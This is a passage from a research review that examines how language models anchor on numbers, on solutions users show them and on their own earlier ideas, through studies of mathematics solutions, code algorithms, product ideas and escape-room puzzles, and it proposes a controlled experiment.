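A list of mostly obvious ideas doesn't by itself show that the user's solution caused the lack of variety. Suppose somebody proposes a parachute for the egg, asks GPT-4o for genuinely different solutions, and gets 30 ideas, of which 24 slow the fall, cushion the landing or wrap the egg. That is 80%, the same share Desdevises found when nobody had mentioned a parachute.

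## Anchoring on a solution the user has shown

To find out whether the parachute influenced those 30 ideas, you have to subtract what GPT-4o proposes when nobody mentions a parachute. Anchoring is that difference. If $m$ is the mechanism of the user's solution, then

$$A = P(m \mid \text{problem and solution}) - P(m \mid \text{problem}),$$

where each $P$ is the share of options that use $m$. A positive $A$ means that the solution has pulled the options towards its own mechanism, and a negative $A$ means that it has pushed them away. A total like 80% can hide either. Suppose ideas that slow the fall make up 20% of GPT-4o's list without the parachute and 35% with it, while cushioning and wrapping shrink by the same amount. The three usual approaches still add up to 80%, but $A$ is 15 percentage points.

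As in the library experiment, the request has to be the same on both sides of the subtraction.

### Numbers as anchors

Most research on anchoring in language models uses numbers. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on two kinds of question. In 60 questions, the model first judged whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number (for instance, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords) and then gave an estimate. The other 40 began with an irrelevant number. A prompt might mention that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then ask how many kilograms a pelican weighs.

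For the first kind, they asked each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and computed the anchoring index:

$$\left|\frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}\right|$$

If the anchors are 500 and 2,500 and the median estimates are 1,000 and 1,600, the index is 600/2,000, or 0.3. In experiments on people, the index is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. When the number was irrelevant, they compared answers with and without it and required an average change of more than 20%.

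By these standards, the anchor shifted GPT-4o's answers on 36.7% of the first kind of question and 12.8% of the second. For Qwen3 235B, which reasons before it answers, the figures were 33.3% and 5.0%. A number that could be the answer seems to have more influence than one that obviously isn't, though the two cut-offs aren't directly comparable. Across both kinds, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3 235B to 60.5% for a tiny model in the same family.

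Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning offers some protection. They compared reasoning models with other, mostly smaller models, however, so size could explain part of the difference. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, came closer to isolating reasoning by switching it on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and by pairing reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen with siblings that don't reason. The models made management decisions on a scale of numbered options, with and without a feature known to bias people. On a scale with $n$ options, the bias score was

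$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1},$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average choices with and without the feature, and $k$ is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction.

Anchoring was the only one of the study's six biases that went in the same direction in the models as in people, and the models' biases didn't reliably shrink as they reasoned more. Telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five anchoring problems, although with so few problems the result just missed significance (p = 0.057). The models were allowed 8,192 tokens of reasoning, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 620 on average and GPT-5.1 only 118, so a model that reasons for several pages might behave differently.

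Anchors seem to matter most for questions whose answers the model hasn't learned. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found an anchoring index of exactly zero for real facts but near-total anchoring for quantities Bose had invented. Bose points out that anchoring on the invented quantities could be rational, since the anchor was the model's only information about an invented commodity. A model's confidence may matter more than its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while unsure models remain susceptible even when accurate. The strength of the effect also varies by model. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured how anchors changed the probabilities that six open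 models gave to possible answers, and found mostly positive effects that varied widely in size.

A plan for late library books is a more complicated anchor than any of these numbers. An estimate can only move up or down, so subtraction shows how far it has moved. An option can keep the librarian's channel and change the mechanism (a text that says the library has renewed the loan), or do the reverse, and a scorer has to decide which is closer to the plan. A plan also carries information. The slot machine has nothing to do with pelicans, but a librarian who proposes text messages has revealed that the library has its borrowers' phone numbers. Good advice would take that into account, so some movement towards the plan may be reasonable. The librarian also asked the model to move away from the anchor, which nobody did in the numerical experiments.

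An example sentence is a little more like a plan. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025) asked models to write a sentence containing certain words in a given order, with or without the example "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." The sentences were less diverse when models saw the example. But the researchers had offered it as an ideal pattern to follow, so copying it wasn't a failure. Even so, the models often ignored it and wrote a more natural sentence.

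Worked examples can also help without visibly changing the method. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) reports an experiment, inspired by research such as Luchins's water-jar experiments, in which worked examples made GPT-4o and two Llama models more accurate at mathematics but didn't change how many steps the models took. The number of steps is a weak test of fixation, because two quite different methods can take the same number.

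### Asking for another solution to a mathematics problem

The test closest to the librarian's request comes from mathematics. In *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024) showed ten models math problems, each with one or more correct solutions, and asked for a different solution. Their dataset, CreativeMath, has 6,469 competition problems and 14,223 solutions from Art of Problem Solving, a website where people post solutions. The test used 400 of these problems, 50 from each of eight competitions ranging from middle school level to the International Mathematical Olympiad. For a problem with three known solutions, a model had to find a new one after seeing the first, then the first two, then all three. Showing different numbers of solutions in this way gave 605 tests per model.

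Ye and colleagues consulted mathematicians and settled on five ways in which two solutions can differ:

- They use fundamentally different methods, such as algebra and geometry.
- They reach the same result through significantly different steps.
- They rely on different assumptions or conditions.
- One applies to a broader class of problems than the other.
- One is significantly simpler or more complex than the other.

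Only the first clearly requires a different mechanism. A longer version of the same argument might pass under the second or fifth, so a "distinct" solution here can be what this reference calls a variant.

The prompt included these criteria, which the judges also used to assess the solutions. The judges were themselves language models: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three had to accept a solution as correct before they considered whether it was distinct, and it then counted as distinct if at least two of them agreed that it was. Before the judging, Ye and colleagues removed any sentences in which the model explained why its solution was new, so that the judges couldn't rely on that explanation.

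| Model | Correct | Correct and distinct | Distinct share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.92% | 66.94% | 95.75% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.84% | 48.76% | 82.87% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.84% | 44.63% | 74.59% |
| GPT-4o | 60.83% | 30.08% | 49.46% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 63.47% | 30.91% | 48.70% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were correct about equally often, but only half of GPT-4o's correct solutions were distinct, against three quarters of Claude's. Skill at mathematics evidently didn't guarantee a second method. On a standard mathematics test, GPT-4o had the best score of the ten models, 76.6%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58.5%. (Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging its own work here, but it needed the vote of at least one other judge.)

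The last column overstates GPT-4o's tendency to copy because it leaves out wrong answers, many of which were presumably attempts at something new. Of all GPT-4o's answers, 30% were correct and distinct, 31% were correct repeats, and 39% were wrong. Every prompt contained a correct solution, so GPT-4o could have avoided most of those errors by copying it. Still, GPT-4o gave correct repeats far more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did so in only 3% of its answers.

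Ye and colleagues also report that about 95% of the distinct solutions differed from every human solution in the dataset, which they present as evidence that models can go beyond human knowledge. But in 400 of the 605 tests, the model was shown all the human solutions to the problem, so any solution that differed from the ones shown automatically differed from every human solution in the dataset.

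Most models, but not all, improved when shown more solutions. GPT-4o was correct 58.25% of the time after seeing one solution, 64.94% after two and 66.67% after three. These percentages come from different sets of problems, though, since only 154 of the 400 problems had a second solution and only 42 had a third. Gemini 1.5 Pro's perfect score with four solutions is based on eight problems.

Ye and colleagues grouped the tests by how many known solutions they had held back, to see how extra solutions affected distinctness. The share of GPT-4o's correct solutions that were distinct fell from 57.69% with two held back to 53.33% with one and 47.35% with none. They compare this decline with the way people's creativity often drops as they see more examples. But Mixtral 8x22B's share rose from 33.33% with two held back to 56.07% with none, and three other models' shares also rose.

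The groups contain different problems here too. A problem with two solutions held back must have at least three in the test, while the group with none held back includes 246 problems with only one. Those problems may have fewer sensible methods, which would make a distinct solution harder to find regardless of what the model was shown.

On harder problems, the models produced fewer correct solutions, but a larger share of those were distinct. On the easiest competition, the ten models were correct 71.8% of the time on average, and 55.39% of their correct solutions were distinct. On the International Mathematical Olympiad, the figures were 35.6% and 78.86%. Ye and colleagues suggest that difficulty pushes models away from familiar strategies. The cause could also be that long solutions have more steps in which to differ. The olympiad figures are doubtful because the judges checked only whether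 a new solution reached the same result as the known ones. This is a weak test of a proof when the problem already states the result.

None of this measures anchoring, because Ye and colleagues always showed the model at least one solution. They started with the earliest posted, which they say is often the most common and intuitive, so a model may well have used the same method without seeing it. About half of GPT-4o's correct solutions repeated a method it had seen. The published figures are consistent with showing a solution and asking for another having either raised or lowered the use of that method. If GPT-4o would have used it 30% of the time anyway, its use rose by about 20 points, but if it would have used it 70% of the time, its use fell by about 20 points and GPT-4o was doing what the prompt asked.

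### Newer models on the same task

Hou and colleagues repeated the test on 17 models for *CreativityPrism*, after removing 27 olympiad problems that required proofs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone judged whether solutions were correct, with 91% accuracy on a sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether the solutions were distinct, again by majority vote.

| Model | Correct | Distinct share of correct solutions |
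|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.43% | 81.59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.72% | 77.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.08% | 76.67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.43% | 76.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.21% | 67.92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.85% | 64.31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.06% | 20.65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.19% | 10.48% |

The gap between GPT-4o's 49.46% and GPT-4.1's 76.01% does not establish that newer models depart from a shown solution more readily. Ye and colleagues found that 82.87% of Llama 3 70B's correct solutions were distinct, compared with 20.65% for its successor, Llama 3.3 70B. Some of that fall may be real, but the judges had changed and may well have been stricter. People also find it hard to judge distinctness consistently. When annotators assessed 48 of the solutions, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect). In Hou and colleagues' results, where the judges were the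 same for every model, the larger models generally did much better than the small ones.

One of their examples asks for the largest power of 2 that divides $13^4 - 11^4$. Both of the known solutions factor the expression as a difference of squares:

$$13^4 - 11^4 = (13^2 + 11^2)(13^2 - 11^2) = 290 \times 48$$

GPT-4.1 instead worked out both powers, subtracted to get 13,920, and halved the result until it reached an odd number. That took five halvings, so the answer is $2^5$, or 32. The method is correct and different, but it takes more work. It would be impractical by hand if the exponents were 40 instead of 4, so a student looking for a second method might not find it useful. The example also shows why the control condition is important. Factoring is the textbook approach, and GPT-4.1 might well have used it if it had not been shown a solution. In that case, showing it the solution and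 asking for another moved it away from its usual method.

Hou and colleagues warn that later models may have seen more of the competition problems and their solutions in training. The newest model in their comparison dates from April 2025. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested more recent models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) by asking for several distinct strategies for each mathematics problem. The prompt includes no solution from the user, so it could serve as the control condition that CreativeMath lacks. Measuring anchoring would require running the same models on the same problems again with a solution in the prompt.

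### Incidental words and the choice of algorithm

A study of programming does have such a baseline. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) asked models to write programs for 11 tasks, each solvable with several algorithms. They compared the algorithms the models chose with and without a cue, meaning words in the prompt outside the task description. This comparison is the same subtraction as $A$, with a cue in place of a solution. Some cues suggested a priority, such as "Execution speed is the top priority." Others were placebos, such as a team name or a colour theme.

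The main experiment had 46,535 runs on 15 model configurations. When the prompt imported functools, a Python library with a ready-made tool for storing results, 82.9% of programs for one task used recursion with stored results, compared with 17.1% without the import. In a task that required visiting every item in a tree, 89% of programs used recursion when the prompt stressed readability, and none did when it stressed saving memory. The programs nearly always passed their tests in both cases, so a user who only checked that the code worked wouldn't have noticed the change.

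The largest shifts reached 100 percentage points. Each shift is the difference between the two cues of one kind that differ most, and each model usually ran only five times per cue, so a single program counts for 20 points. Even at temperature zero, 16.5% of identical prompts produced more than one type of algorithm when repeated. Chance therefore accounts for some of the measured shift, especially for the placebos, where the average was 26 points but the median was zero. The functools result is more reliable because it combines all 15 configurations.

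The placebos, which were irrelevant identifiers, may also have narrowed the models' choices. In the task affected by functools, 35% of programs used the most common memory-saving method when the prompt had no cue, compared with 68% to 84% when it contained a placebo. Narula and colleagues don't establish why.

Naming the algorithm in the prompt was the most reliable remedy they tested. In 120 runs with a named algorithm, every program passed its tests, and 118 used the requested algorithm, counting different names for the same algorithm as a match. When the prompt described GPT-5 as a computer science professor, for example, the model attempted an advanced method called matrix exponentiation in four of five runs and failed the tests every time. It succeeded in all five runs when the prompt simply asked for matrix exponentiation.

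Jangra and Muresan had less success when they named a neglected approach in the prompt. Their models used it only about a third of the time. Narula and colleagues ran this test on textbook tasks with mostly stronger models, which may explain the difference.

If one import line can change the algorithm this much, a full solution in the prompt could plausibly do so too. It contains many possible cues, including a method, a tool and a set of priorities, and deleting the plan may not remove them all. If a librarian leaves out the text message but mentions the library's texting service, the prompt still contains a cue much like the functools import.

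The comparison is limited because Narula and colleagues never asked a model to depart from a cue. Their remedy also requires the user to know what to ask for. A programmer can name matrix exponentiation, but a librarian who could already name automatic renewal and return boxes would have little need for the assistant to suggest them.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether seeing a user's solution changes the options a current model offers when the user wants different ones. Ye and colleagues asked for a different solution but always showed one first. Narula and colleagues had a baseline but didn't ask for solutions that differed from the cue. Chen and colleagues watched designers work with ChatGPT but had no matching set of conversations in which nobody had supplied an idea.

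The library experiment could fill this gap if it had five conditions:

| Condition | What the assistant sees before the request | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | Too many books come back late | Six solutions that work in different ways |
| Filler | The problem and an irrelevant detail as long as the plan | Six solutions that work in different ways |
| Plan, neutral request | The problem and the texting plan | Six solutions that work in different ways |
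| Plan, request to depart | The problem and the texting plan | Six solutions genuinely different from the plan |
| Other plan, request to depart | The problem and a plan for return boxes | Six solutions genuinely different from the plan |

The filler condition is there because of the placebos. If a paragraph about the colour of the library cards narrows the options as much as the texting plan does, the extra text, rather than the plan, is causing the narrowing.

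The main measure should be the mechanism of the first option, since the assistant's earlier options can't have influenced it. (A model that reasons before replying may still have considered others.) Let $r_0$ be the share of first options that are reminders with the filler, $r_1$ the share with the plan and the neutral request, and $r_2$ the share with the plan and the request to depart from it. Then

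$$r_2 - r_0 = (r_1 - r_0) + (r_2 - r_1),$$

where the first bracket is anchoring and the second is the effect of the instruction. Suppose the three shares are 40%, 60% and 25%. The plan adds 20 points and the instruction removes 35, so the librarian gets fewer reminders by showing the plan than by hiding it, even though the plan does attract the model. If the last share is 50% instead, the instruction works only partly, and the librarian would do better to leave the plan out.

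Like the second anchor in Huang and colleagues' fjord question, the return-box plan makes it possible to compare answers to identically worded requests that differ only in the plan shown. If reminders are rarer after the texting plan and return boxes are rarer after the return-box plan, the model is moving away from whatever the user has shown. If each plan makes its own mechanism more common, the model is staying close to the plan despite the request.

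The hardest part is giving every condition the same facts. The texting plan reveals that the library has phone numbers, so an assistant that sees the plan has more information than one that doesn't. But mentioning phone numbers in the control condition could suggest texting. A reasonable compromise is to give all five conditions the same short list of resources, such as borrowers' postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers, a small budget, and two part-time staff. Half of the conversations that include a plan could attribute it to a neighbouring library instead of the user, to check whether the model is just deferring to the user.

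Before scoring, the experimenter should remove phrases such as "unlike your text message" so that the judges can't tell which condition an option came from. Ye and colleagues did the same with their models' explanations. Language models could then sort the options by mechanism, while people check a sample from every condition.

Five runs per condition would be far too few. The experiment needs about 385 conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50%. Kraishan treats each problem, rather than each reply, as an independent observation. The same rule would apply here, so a general result would need perhaps 30 or 40 problems, each with an obvious plan and an odd one.

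It would also need models from several companies, because seeing the same plan could make one assistant more likely to use it and another less likely. In Narula and colleagues' experiment, the description of a computer science professor led Claude Sonnet 4 to use matrix exponentiation successfully and GPT-5 to try it and fail, while Gemini 3 Flash used the simplest method available.

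## Fixation on the assistant's own earlier ideas and failed attempts

When the assistant writes its sixth option, the conversation already contains the librarian's plan and the assistant's first five options. Those five could make the sixth more like them, or they could help the assistant avoid repeating itself.

### Ten fitness products in a row

Deng and colleagues compared how people and GPT-4o generate a sequence of ideas. They recruited 121 people online and excluded those who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, which left 99. Each person entered ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time, with their earlier ideas in view. GPT-4o did the same in 99 separate sessions. The researchers requested one idea per call and included the session's earlier ideas each time, as a chat program would.

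The researchers assigned each idea three of the 28 categories, one each for context, need and form, and counted how many different categories a session had covered after each idea. They fitted a straight line to these counts and used its slope, $\beta$, to measure fixation. A lower slope means more fixation. Suppose a session produces a smart dumbbell, then a smart jump rope, then a meditation app for groups of friends. The dumbbell adds three categories. The rope adds only one (cardio), because it is also smart equipment for tracking progress, and the app adds three. The counts are 3, 4 and 7, so the slope is 2.

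After the first idea, each new one added an average of 1.020 categories for people and 1.023 for GPT-4o (p = 0.90), so a typical list of ten ideas covered roughly 12 of the 28 categories.

Deng and colleagues compare these slopes with a maximum of 3.0 and conclude that people and the model both fixate substantially. That maximum is a harsh standard, because every idea has to change the context, the need and the form at once to reach it. Someone who picked all three at random would repeat many categories by chance and average only about 1.75. People and GPT-4o are still well below that, but some of the shortfall is common sense, since fitness apps are a more likely product than fitness furniture.

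The slope also can't show that early ideas caused the repetition. An assistant with a bias towards gadgets in a given session will keep proposing them, even if none of its ideas influences the next. The same problem applies to the engineering students who drew levers first and more levers afterwards.

Comparing one long conversation with several short ones, as proposed for the library, can separate the influence of earlier ideas from the model's own taste. Deng and colleagues' published numbers allow a rough version of this comparison, because they also drew groups of ten sessions at random and counted the categories in their first ideas. GPT-4o's ten first ideas covered 8.71 categories on average, compared with roughly 12 for ten ideas in a single session. So GPT-4o's ideas were more varied when its earlier ideas were in the conversation than when it started afresh each time, the opposite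 of what you would expect if early ideas mainly narrow later ones.

Ten first ideas from ten different people covered 14.29 categories, while ten ideas from one person covered about 12. Ten people also draw on different life experiences, so this difference doesn't show that early ideas held people back.

Each request asked GPT-4o for a "new" idea, so the model could use its earlier ideas to avoid repeats. Those ideas may still have led it to similar ones, and without that influence a session might have reached 15 categories instead of 12. The comparison measures only the net of these two effects. Its result agrees with Jangra and Muresan's programming experiment, in which a model's programs were about twice as diverse when it saw its previous ones and had to depart from them.

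### Personas spread the sessions apart and narrow each one

If fresh sessions all start in the same place, one remedy is to give each a different persona. Deng and colleagues ran 99 more sessions with ordinary personas, short descriptions of people drawn at random from a public collection of more than 200,000. The personas included a palaeontologist, a bride looking for traditional Indian jewellery, and a retired politician who had once campaigned for library funding. Another 99 sessions used well-known figures from the fitness business, such as a co-founder of Peloton. In both sets, the model had to write all ten ideas from that person's perspective.

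With the ordinary personas, GPT-4o's ideas were about as varied as the crowd's. In 990 ideas, GPT-4o used 89 different combinations of context, need and form without a persona, 164 with the fitness entrepreneurs, and 208 with the ordinary personas, the same number as the 99 people. Ten first ideas from the ordinary personas covered 14.05 categories, compared with 14.29 for people's.

Within each session, however, the ordinary personas lowered the slope from 1.023 to 0.875, which is about one category fewer in a list of ten. The entrepreneur personas had no detectable effect on the slope (0.985). Deng and colleagues suggest that an ordinary description constrains the model more because it gives more concrete everyday cues.

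The repetition they call fixation comes from the persona rather than from an early idea. The persona and the instruction to follow it stay in the conversation throughout. A model playing a football fan would keep proposing football products even if it couldn't see its earlier ideas, and it would be right to, because it was told to follow the persona.

### Short titles, then revision

Deng and colleagues also tried to get more varied ideas from each session with a procedure from earlier work. The prompt told the model to list ten short titles, revise them to make them bolder and more different from each other, and then describe each idea in one sentence. A title contains less text than a finished idea, so it should influence what follows less, and the instruction to revise is meant to push the model away from its usual answers.

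The slope rose from 1.023 to 1.354, or about 15 categories in ten ideas. With ordinary personas it rose from 0.875 to 1.067. Personas and revision together gave the most varied collection. With 83 sessions or people per condition, it contained 240 combinations, compared with 196 for people and 85 for the model without personas or revision.

The procedure didn't help people. Another 83 participants wrote ten short summaries on one page, then saw them again with a request to make them more distinct and expand each to at least 75 characters. Their slope was 1.035, hardly different from the 1.020 of those who had entered ideas one by one (p = 0.70). Deng and colleagues compare this to the trouble people have when told not to think of a white bear. The on-screen instructions may also have contributed, because they let participants keep any idea that already felt unique and just add detail to it.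 The model's prompt didn't offer that option.

There are two reasons to doubt that the titles caused the gain. First, the format changed along with the instructions. The model had written one idea per call, and now it wrote all ten in a single call, but no group of sessions wrote ten ideas at once without revising them. Second, a follow-up in the appendix kept the original format as far as possible, giving GPT-4o the ten finished ideas from one of its earlier sessions and asking it to make them bolder and more different. This raised the slope only to 1.105, a quarter of the original gain. With personas, the slope went from 0.875 to 0.930, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Perhaps finished ideas are harder to move away from than titles, as Deng and colleagues would predict, or perhaps most of the original gain came from writing all ten ideas at once.

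The other reason is that the prompt told the model to return only the final list and "no other text". GPT-4o doesn't write out reasoning before it replies, so it had nowhere to write or revise the draft titles. A more likely cause of its gain is the instruction that no two ideas should be the same, which was missing from the one-at-a-time sessions.

### The same test on newer models

Deng and colleagues repeated both studies on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table's first-ideas column shows how many categories the first ideas from ten separate sessions fell into, and the other columns show the slope within a session.

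| | First ideas | No persona | Ordinary persona | Revision | Persona and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.29 | 1.020 | – | 1.035 | – |
| GPT-4o | 8.71 | 1.023 | 0.875 | 1.354 | 1.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.14 | 0.895 | 0.680 | 1.204 | 0.995 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.22 | 0.992 | 0.816 | 1.410 | 1.215 |

Within sessions, personas narrow the list and the revision prompt widens it in all three models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which can draft any number of titles in its reasoning, gained slightly more from the prompt than GPT-4o did.

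Surprisingly, nearly every fresh session with GPT-5.6 Sol began with the same sort of product. Its score in the first-ideas column is 4.22, and ten ideas that matched in context, need and form would score 3. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem is growing as models advance, possibly because recent post-training concentrates a model on a single preferred answer. But one model is weak evidence of a trend, and the first ideas from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also much newer than GPT-4o, were slightly more varied than GPT-4o's. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have changed its first ideas.

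There is some evidence that reasoning helps. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports on research ideas that models derived from scientists' own papers and that 6,749 of those scientists rated. Models without reasoning produced a narrow cluster of similar ideas, while reasoning models explored a wider range. (None of the models spontaneously proposed that an effect doesn't exist, a kind of hypothesis people offered more freely.)

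With GPT-5.6 Sol, asking for ten ideas in one conversation would cover about twelve categories, while asking for one idea in each of ten new conversations would cover about four. Starting a new conversation for each idea would therefore lose most of the variety, even though it seems like a good way to escape the assistant's earlier ideas.

### When the game blocks a route

Unlike these models, those tested in *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) were told that an idea had failed and that a particular solution was off limits. The test, MUTATE, consists of ten text puzzles much like escape rooms. An agent (a model that acts one step at a time and sees the result) moves between rooms, examines objects, collects and combines tools, uses them on things and enters codes. In one puzzle it has to get rid of a beehive. It can put on protective clothing and take down the nest, calm the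 bees with newspaper smoke, restore the phone number on a flyer and call experts, or lure the swarm to a tree in the garden.

These four routes have different mechanisms, and the agent gets four attempts to find them. Once it has used a route, the game blocks it. The prompt for the next attempt lists the action that completed the route as forbidden and tells the agent to find a different solution. That is close to the librarian's request, except that the solution to avoid is the agent's own. Six of the puzzles have one stage and four have two, with four routes per stage, for a total of 56. (The published catalogue leaves one of these empty, so a perfect player could find 55.)

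Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most routes of the eight models, 30 (53.6%). GPT-5.4 found 27, Qwen3 235B 22 and Llama 4 Maverick 13, while two smaller models found 7 each. Four graduate students averaged 44.75 routes (79.9%).

The students had an advantage, because each agent could remember only its last ten steps. The four students also came from the researchers' own laboratory and neighbouring ones, so four other people might have done worse. The score also combines having an idea with carrying it out, so an agent that thinks of smoking out the bees but can't work out how to light the newspaper gets the same zero as one that never thinks of smoke.

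Park and colleagues describe a recurring "mechanism shift failure", in which one way of solving the puzzle stops working and the model switches tools but keeps the same mechanism. In a puzzle set in a laundry, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faced a rusted gate that it was no longer allowed to loosen with detergent. It had already tried a metal pipe, a dolly and a coin on the gate. It next tried a rolling basket, then decided to put the detergent on the metal pipe. All of these were attempts to lever or lubricate the same gate. Other routes into the basement included moving a washing machine with the dolly and working out a passcode.

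The detergent on the pipe is a variant in this reference's sense. Claude obeyed the wording of the ban by no longer applying detergent directly to the gate, but it kept the mechanism of the solution it was supposed to replace.

Another recurring failure is to build the right tool and then use it on the most visible target instead of where it would work. The boundary between the two failures isn't sharp. Park and colleagues put GPT-5.4's behaviour at a fingerprint safe in this second group, although it looks much like the first. The model entered three versions of a number from a sticky note, one after another, without checking whether the note had anything to do with the safe.

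The paper reports both failures, staying with one mechanism and clumsy play, in all eight models but doesn't count them. So it isn't clear how many of the 26 routes Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed were due to each.

### ReDNA and what it hides

Park and colleagues argue that both failures occur because an agent generates its next move with the goal and its past failures in the input, which leads it to reject unusual ideas before properly considering them. Their remedy, ReDNA, is meant to separate generating ideas from judging them.

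ReDNA records failures by object. Under "beehive", for example, it lists everything the agent has tried on the beehive and what happened each time. When the failures on one object pass a set number, ReDNA switches to a special two-phase prompt for one move. In the first phase, the model is supposed to see only the object, the room, the available tools and the possible actions, not the goal or the past failures. It proposes two to four things it could do with them. In the second phase, the model sees the goal and the failures again and chooses among its proposals. With the beehive, it might propose smoke and a water hose, then reject the hose because earlier attempts showed that disturbing the bees makes them angrier.

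The table shows the percentage of routes each model found with an ordinary agent, with ReDNA, and with EscapeAgent, an older method that keeps a list of unsolved tasks and suggests uses for each new tool. The last column comes from three additional runs per model at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | Ordinary agent | EscapeAgent | ReDNA | Ordinary agent and ReDNA, further runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
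| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 66.1% | 73.2% | 50.0%, 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.2% | 62.5% | 67.9% | 47.0%, 64.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.3% | 60.7% | 64.3% | 40.5%, 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.2% | 41.1% | 51.8% | 24.4%, 53.0% |

ReDNA helped every model and beat EscapeAgent each time. In the further runs, the gains shrank from about 20 points to 11 for Claude and from 25 to under 16 for Qwen. Models also still missed some solutions with ReDNA. For example, one puzzle can be solved by covering a loud speaker with a comforter, stopping the laptop with a bookend, guessing the laptop's password or closing a closet door. GPT-5.4 found only the closet door solution, with or without ReDNA.

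The improvement is real, but hiding the goal and the failures may have contributed little to it. The published prompt puts both phases into a single request, with the goal and the list of failed attempts further down, under the heading for the second phase. The model's first-phase proposals can therefore depend on everything that ReDNA is meant to withhold. The prompt also includes an instruction to explain what the latest failure implies before comparing the candidates.

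Results from a partial version of ReDNA support the same conclusion. With only the record of failures and no special prompt, GPT-5.4 found 33 routes instead of 27, and with the complete method it found 38. Six of the eleven extra routes therefore came from showing the model its failures in a more orderly way. The other five came with the two-phase prompt, which also includes an instruction to find "substantially different" mechanisms, and that instruction alone might have produced them.

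Park and colleagues did use separate requests in one experiment, on the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for unusual uses of an everyday object. The first request contained only the object. The second added the criterion of creativity and a list of uses from earlier runs, and the model selected and elaborated the best candidates. Originality rose from 2.91 with the ordinary prompt to 3.77 on a five-point scale. This is only slightly better evidence for withholding information from the first request, because the ordinary prompt lacked both the selection step and the list of earlier uses to avoid.

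### Adjusting the formula

Software design offers a more direct test of whether a model's earlier solutions hold it back. In *MetaMuse*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) worked on caches, which are small, fast stores of data a computer may soon need again. When the cache is full, an algorithm decides what to discard. Well-known rules discard the data that has gone unused the longest, is used least often, or arrived first.

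Researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 for new cache algorithms. In one version of the experiment, the prompt contained all the algorithms the model had already produced, and in the other it contained none. To ignore differences in wording, the researchers ran each algorithm on 30 simulated workloads and matched it to the known rule that performed most like it. In both versions, the 1,200 algorithms clustered around the famous rules.

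This is the comparison missing from the fitness study, because the only difference is whether the model sees its earlier work. Ma, Liang and colleagues measured how unevenly the algorithms were spread over nine known rules, where 0 would be perfectly even. Llama and DeepSeek scored 0.11 with and without their earlier algorithms. GPT-4o scored 0.14 without them and 0.11 with them, so if anything they helped it slightly. By this measure, the models' own earlier ideas weren't what held them near the textbook. The clustering was there without them, which makes it homogeneity. (The measure is coarse, however, and could miss a model that kept returning to its own first design within one of the nine groups.)

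The wording of a request can itself keep a model close to earlier designs. When Ma, Liang and colleagues told models to create new caching algorithms by altering previous ones, the models tended to adjust the scoring function. This formula scores each item in the cache, for instance by how recently and how often the computer has used it, so that the algorithm can discard the item with the lowest score. Changing the weight on recency gives a slightly different algorithm. Dividing the cache into sections with separate rules would be a new design, on an upper branch of the tree of differences, but the models tended to ignore such options.

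That observation is not quantified, so its strength is hard to judge. The behavior is also not quite a failure, because a request to alter an existing algorithm invites small changes, much as "improve my reminder" invites a better reminder.

To get larger jumps between ideas, MetaMuse gives the model four random dictionary words and has it develop an algorithm from them step by step. For example, "flower" might suggest a ring of petals, which might then suggest arranging storage in a circle. The three models produced on average between 1.47 and 1.78 times as many distinct cache algorithms with this method as with other automated methods. Two algorithms counted as distinct only if they performed differently, so rewording an algorithm could not raise the score. One of the best designs divided the cache into sections.

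### Stopping at the first attempt

A model can also stick with its first idea because it never looks for another. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI, may have seen this when it tested models on tasks from its own daily work.

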